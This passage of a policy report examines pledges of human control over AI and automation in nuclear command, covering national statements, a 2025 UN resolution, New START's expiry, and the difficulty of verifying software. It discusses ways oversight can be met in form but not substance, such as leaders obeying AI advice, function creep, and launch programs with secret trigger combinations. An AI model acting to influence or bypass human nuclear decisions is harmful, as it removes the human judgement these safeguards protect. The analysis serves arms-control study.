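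| China and the United States, November 2024 | "Human control" | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| India, November 2025 | Decisions "would be taken by humans" | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| China, November 2025 | "Human control" | "All relevant weapons systems" |

The most important word in the two 2022 pledges is "informing", because it extends them to systems that inform the person deciding on nuclear use, such as a program that classifies a radar signal as an attack. The 2024 joint affirmation by President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping covers only the final decision. It was still the first statement in which China accepted human control over nuclear weapons in particular.

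China has since returned to vaguer language. Saalman notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control applies human control to "relevant" weapons systems without naming nuclear ones. That wording could cover more weapons than the 2024 affirmation or fewer, since China has not said which systems are relevant. The white paper also requires that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", but someone can be responsible for a machine's action without having approved it.

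American policy has also become harder to discern. Saalman notes that the Trump administration issued no official review of nuclear posture in 2025, and that its AI plan of that year put competitiveness ahead of regulation. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This use is compatible with the 2022 pledge if people check the results, so the pledge needs to say how they should check them.

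The United States promises human control over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement", a looser standard, over the use of force with conventional weapons. Saalman thinks this difference could complicate rules for platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The standard that applies to a drone might change when a crew changes its payload, even though its software stays the same.

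### What American law adds

A president can withdraw a pledge made in a policy document. Congress put part of the pledge into the defence authorization act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The provision is only a statement of policy, with no penalty or ban on spending. It also applies more clearly to carrying out the decision than to the information on which the decision is based.

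A bill that Senator Edward Markey and members of both parties introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The bill defined such control as covering the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use, which would have ruled out funding a system that decides by itself when to retaliate. It did not pass in that Congress. The John Quincy Adams Society's *Modernizing Arms Control* argues that the United States should write human oversight into law, but that this would not be enough without safety research and agreements with China. An American law would make an American promise more believable, although it would not bind other countries.

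### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico tried to turn the separate statements into a general rule by proposing the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their systems with AI will "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

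The demand covers any automatic system, but the policies that states should publish concern only systems that use AI. A government that did not count hand-written rules as AI could therefore build a fully automatic version of Perimeter without contradicting its published policy.

The resolution's opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

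Russia objected that a commitment on human control was premature. In a speech recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argued that states had no shared definition of AI or human control, so any commitment would be open to varied interpretations. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the issue mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia is right that shared definitions are lacking, but a rule can name the action it forbids, such as sending a launch order that no person has approved. That rule would apply whether or not the program sending the order counts as AI.

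India abstained, although its delegate made the statement quoted in the table. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), he also argued that AI might improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Some supporters also criticized the text. Switzerland voted in favour but said it did not address the specific problems of keeping human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear-weapon states, which still did not support it.

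Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, although it took note of their pledges. This may be partly because the pledges cover only actions that the three states themselves consider critical, while the Assembly demanded control over entire systems and asked for published policies. The American government was also hostile to UN involvement in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025 because it might lead to a "global governance regime". *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that, in the same explanation, the United States also called UN decisions about the future of AI a violation of national sovereignty.

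The NPT's next review conference, in spring 2026, did not settle what human control means either. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that there were still no agreed definitions, rules or accountability mechanisms. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

### Four cases under one rule

In their shortest form, these pledges require a human to decide on nuclear use. The purpose is presumably to have a person who knows the current situation and is free to refuse judge whether to use a nuclear weapon. A system can meet the requirement without serving this purpose.

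| Case | Does a human decide on nuclear use? | Is the purpose served? |
|---|---|---|
| A torpedo out of contact for days | Yes, at launch | Partly, because the decision may be out of date |
| An armed drone on patrol | Yes, if it needs a new order to attack | Yes, as far as the decision to attack is concerned |
| A retaliation system switched on in advance | Only if switching it on counts as deciding | No, unless people confirm the launch later |
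| An AI adviser that a human obeys | Yes | No |

A leader who launches a Poseidon torpedo against a port has decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the launch satisfies the rule that a human must make that decision. But the warhead could explode more than three days later. The American pledge also covers decisions to end nuclear use, though it promises only that a human will take part in them. Even if a human decides to call off the attack, a torpedo in deep water may never receive the order.

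In a 2021 position paper, China used a stricter phrase, calling for efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". Applied to nuclear weapons, this would exclude a torpedo that nobody can recall, as well as ordinary ballistic missiles, unless their owners could stop them in flight. China relies heavily on such missiles, so it probably did not mean the phrase that way.

The armed drone satisfies the rule because nobody has yet decided to use its weapon. The case would be harder if its software were set to attack on losing contact. Its owner could still claim that a human had chosen that response in advance, but the loss of contact would have determined when the attack took place. None of the pledges clearly covers the patrol's other dangers, such as a crash or an enemy capturing the warhead, because the pledges concern decisions about using the weapon rather than custody of it.

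The wording of the pledges is unclear when applied to an automatic retaliation system. If a president switches on a fully automatic system in a crisis and sensors trigger a launch six hours later, the president has decided to launch, by Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning. But if the system mistakenly detected an attack, the president never decided on the launch that occurred. The 2022 pledges handle this case better than the Biden–Xi affirmation because they cover actions critical to informing the decision, and concluding that an attack is under way is surely one of them. Perimeter in its semi-automatic form meets the requirement for human control as long as the duty officers can refuse to launch.

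The pledges are easiest to meet when AI only advises. If it recommends a strike and the president agrees, a human has made the decision, as the pledges require, even if the president had no time to examine the recommendation and no other source of information. If leaders followed wrong advice as often as the students in Skitka and her colleagues' flight experiment, keeping a human in the loop would stop only about one wrong recommendation in three. Leaders could do much better or worse than the students, but their decisions would satisfy the wording of the pledges either way.

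The rule therefore excludes machines with open-ended authority to start a nuclear war, which no state is known to want. It does much less to limit how a machine might influence or anticipate the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) raises the related problem that autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could also escalate a conflict towards nuclear war. A swarm of conventional drones that damaged a missile base would not breach any of the pledges in the table.

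### What New START counted

Arms control has traditionally dealt with delivery platforms rather than launch decisions. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, covered intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

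| Platform | Did New START limit it? |
|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile with a glide vehicle | Yes, as an intercontinental missile |
| Crewed heavy bomber with nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Uncrewed heavy bomber with nuclear weapons | Probably, because the definition depended on range and weapons rather than crew |
| Smaller nuclear-armed drone | Generally no |
| Poseidon | No, because it is not a ballistic missile |
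| Burevestnik | No, because it is a cruise missile launched from the ground |
| Space plane | No, though Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit |

Either side could bring up a new kind of strategic weapon in a joint commission, but the other side did not have to accept limits on it. Russia maintained that the treaty did not apply to Poseidon and Burevestnik.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The United States and Russia had already stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits.

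The treaty's expiry changed little for uncrewed vehicles, because the treaty had not limited those closest to service. Indirectly, it could weaken or strengthen the case for them. Russia can now put more warheads on its existing missiles, so it has less need for exotic ways around missile defence. But an American build-up could strengthen the fear of a first strike that makes such weapons attractive.

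A replacement for New START might include Russia's novel nuclear weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, wants an agreement on all Russian nuclear weapons, "both novel and existing strategic systems", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. He also wants it to address China's growing arsenal, but did not explain what each side would gain. The Council for a Livable World, an American advocacy group, suggested that Trump and Putin could keep to New START's limits and resume inspections in the meantime, since Russia had offered to maintain the limits if the United States did.

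### Talks with China

TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* reports that American officials met both delegations separately later in February. China rejected three-way negotiations, and its representative called the idea "not fair, reasonable or realistic" because the Chinese arsenal is so much smaller, according to SpaceWar. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 operational warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump later said that Xi had responded very positively when he raised a three-way cap on warheads in private, but this is only Trump's account.

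Kimball hoped the two leaders would use their September 2026 summit in Washington to start talks on nuclear risks and rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Axios reported that they agreed instead to a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The channel might help if one side's software caused an accident, because the other side could ask what had happened before responding. It does not limit what either side installs in its nuclear forces.

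### Why software is hard to inspect

Pledges of human control can't be verified in the way that limits on missiles can. Countries can count missile silos in satellite images, and inspectors can count the covered objects on a missile's front end. But the same computers in a bunker can run a program that waits for an officer or one that does not, and according to General Khalin, the upgraded Perimeter can already work both ways. An inspector who saw it waiting for an officer one day could not tell whether it would do so the next.

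Inspectors could ask to read the program, but a government would fear that they might find weaknesses an enemy could use. They would also need to know that the program they were shown was the one in use. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, could help with this because in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A state could hand over the hash of an approved program, and inspectors could later check whether the installed copy produced the same hash. A match would show that the file had not changed, but not what the program does, whether the computer was reporting the hash honestly, or whether there was a second computer elsewhere.

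Testing the program from outside has limits too. Suppose it receives 100 signals, each either on or off, and launches only for one secret combination. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 40 trillion years. If the program is simple and rule-based, engineers who can inspect it can instead prove mathematically that it never sends an order without a human code. With machine learning, even the designers may be unable to prove this.

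Physical limits are easier to check. States could agree to put no nuclear warheads on drones and to store none at drone bases. They could install switches between the computers and the launch equipment that only a person can close. Inspectors could count the submarines that carry Poseidon and their launch tubes. A ban on a type of vehicle may therefore be more practical than a limit on how independently the vehicle behaves. However, such a ban would not cover an AI adviser, which needs no special equipment.

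Governments are putting little political effort into the problem. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, with its first meeting in 2027. Russia voted against the proposal and said it would not take part in the group, because it considers such work pointless until states know what treaty they want to verify. The United States also voted against the proposal, citing the cost.

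### Making human control operational

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), Kimball calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These include technical "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead towards nuclear use. One such firebreak would keep the computer that drafts options disconnected from the system that sends orders. That would prevent a recommendation from becoming an order by itself, but the recommendation could still persuade the president. Kimball also wants militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. He calls on governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would do more than any software rule to give a leader time to question a warning.

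More than 60 specialists discussed the same problem in Washington in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes their meeting, distinguishes eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from weapons research and maintenance to advising the president and directing the forces. Participants saw research as less risky and decision support as potentially extremely risky. They worried about "function creep", in which the military approves a tool for one task and gradually comes to use it for a more sensitive one. A program that summarizes sensor data for analysts, for example, might end up supplying the text a president reads in a crisis. One panelist argued that slow human channels are useful because they give governments time to calm a confrontation.

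The federation also proposes testing how people and AI perform together, which would address the case of the obedient president. Examiners could slip wrong advice into exercises and record how often officers reject it. If officers rejected it in all of 29 independent exercises, the examiners could be 95 per cent confident that officers would obey such advice less than 10 per cent of the time, at least under exercise conditions. The result would apply to presidents only if they took part. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but warns that no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis.

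A more exact pledge would specify which action needs approval, who must approve it and when. A state could promise that no nuclear weapon will be released until an authorized person has approved that particular attack after seeing the latest warning information. This would rule out fully automatic retaliation and drones that attack when they lose contact. It would still allow a British submarine commander to act on a dead prime minister's letter. Poseidon would meet this condition only if "released" meant leaving the submarine, so the pledge would also have to define that word.

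### The case against binding limits

A binding limit that nobody can verify may favour the state that cheats. If one side removed AI from its warning systems and the other secretly kept it, the honest side might be slower to process warnings of an attack. This argument is strongest for systems that inform leaders, where speed could be useful, and much weaker for automatic launch, because a state whose weapons can survive an attack gains little from launching a few minutes sooner, whatever its opponent does.

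A broad ban could also remove tools that make nuclear weapons safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible gains in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair, provided people keep the critical decisions. A program that finds a failing sensor before the sensor produces a false alarm reduces the risk of war. The specialists in Washington likewise preferred to encourage lower-risk uses and build norms gradually, and doubted that states could control AI with a system of treaties and inspections like the one for nuclear materials. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and copying software is far easier than enriching uranium.

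Some governments may also want opponents to be unsure whether they have an automatic launch system. An enemy who suspects that killing a country's leaders would trigger an automatic response has another reason not to try, so a small and vulnerable nuclear power could lose some deterrence by renouncing such a system. The United States would lose very little, because its submarines can retaliate without one. It could accept a binding ban on automatic launch and still use AI for maintenance, planning and even warning.
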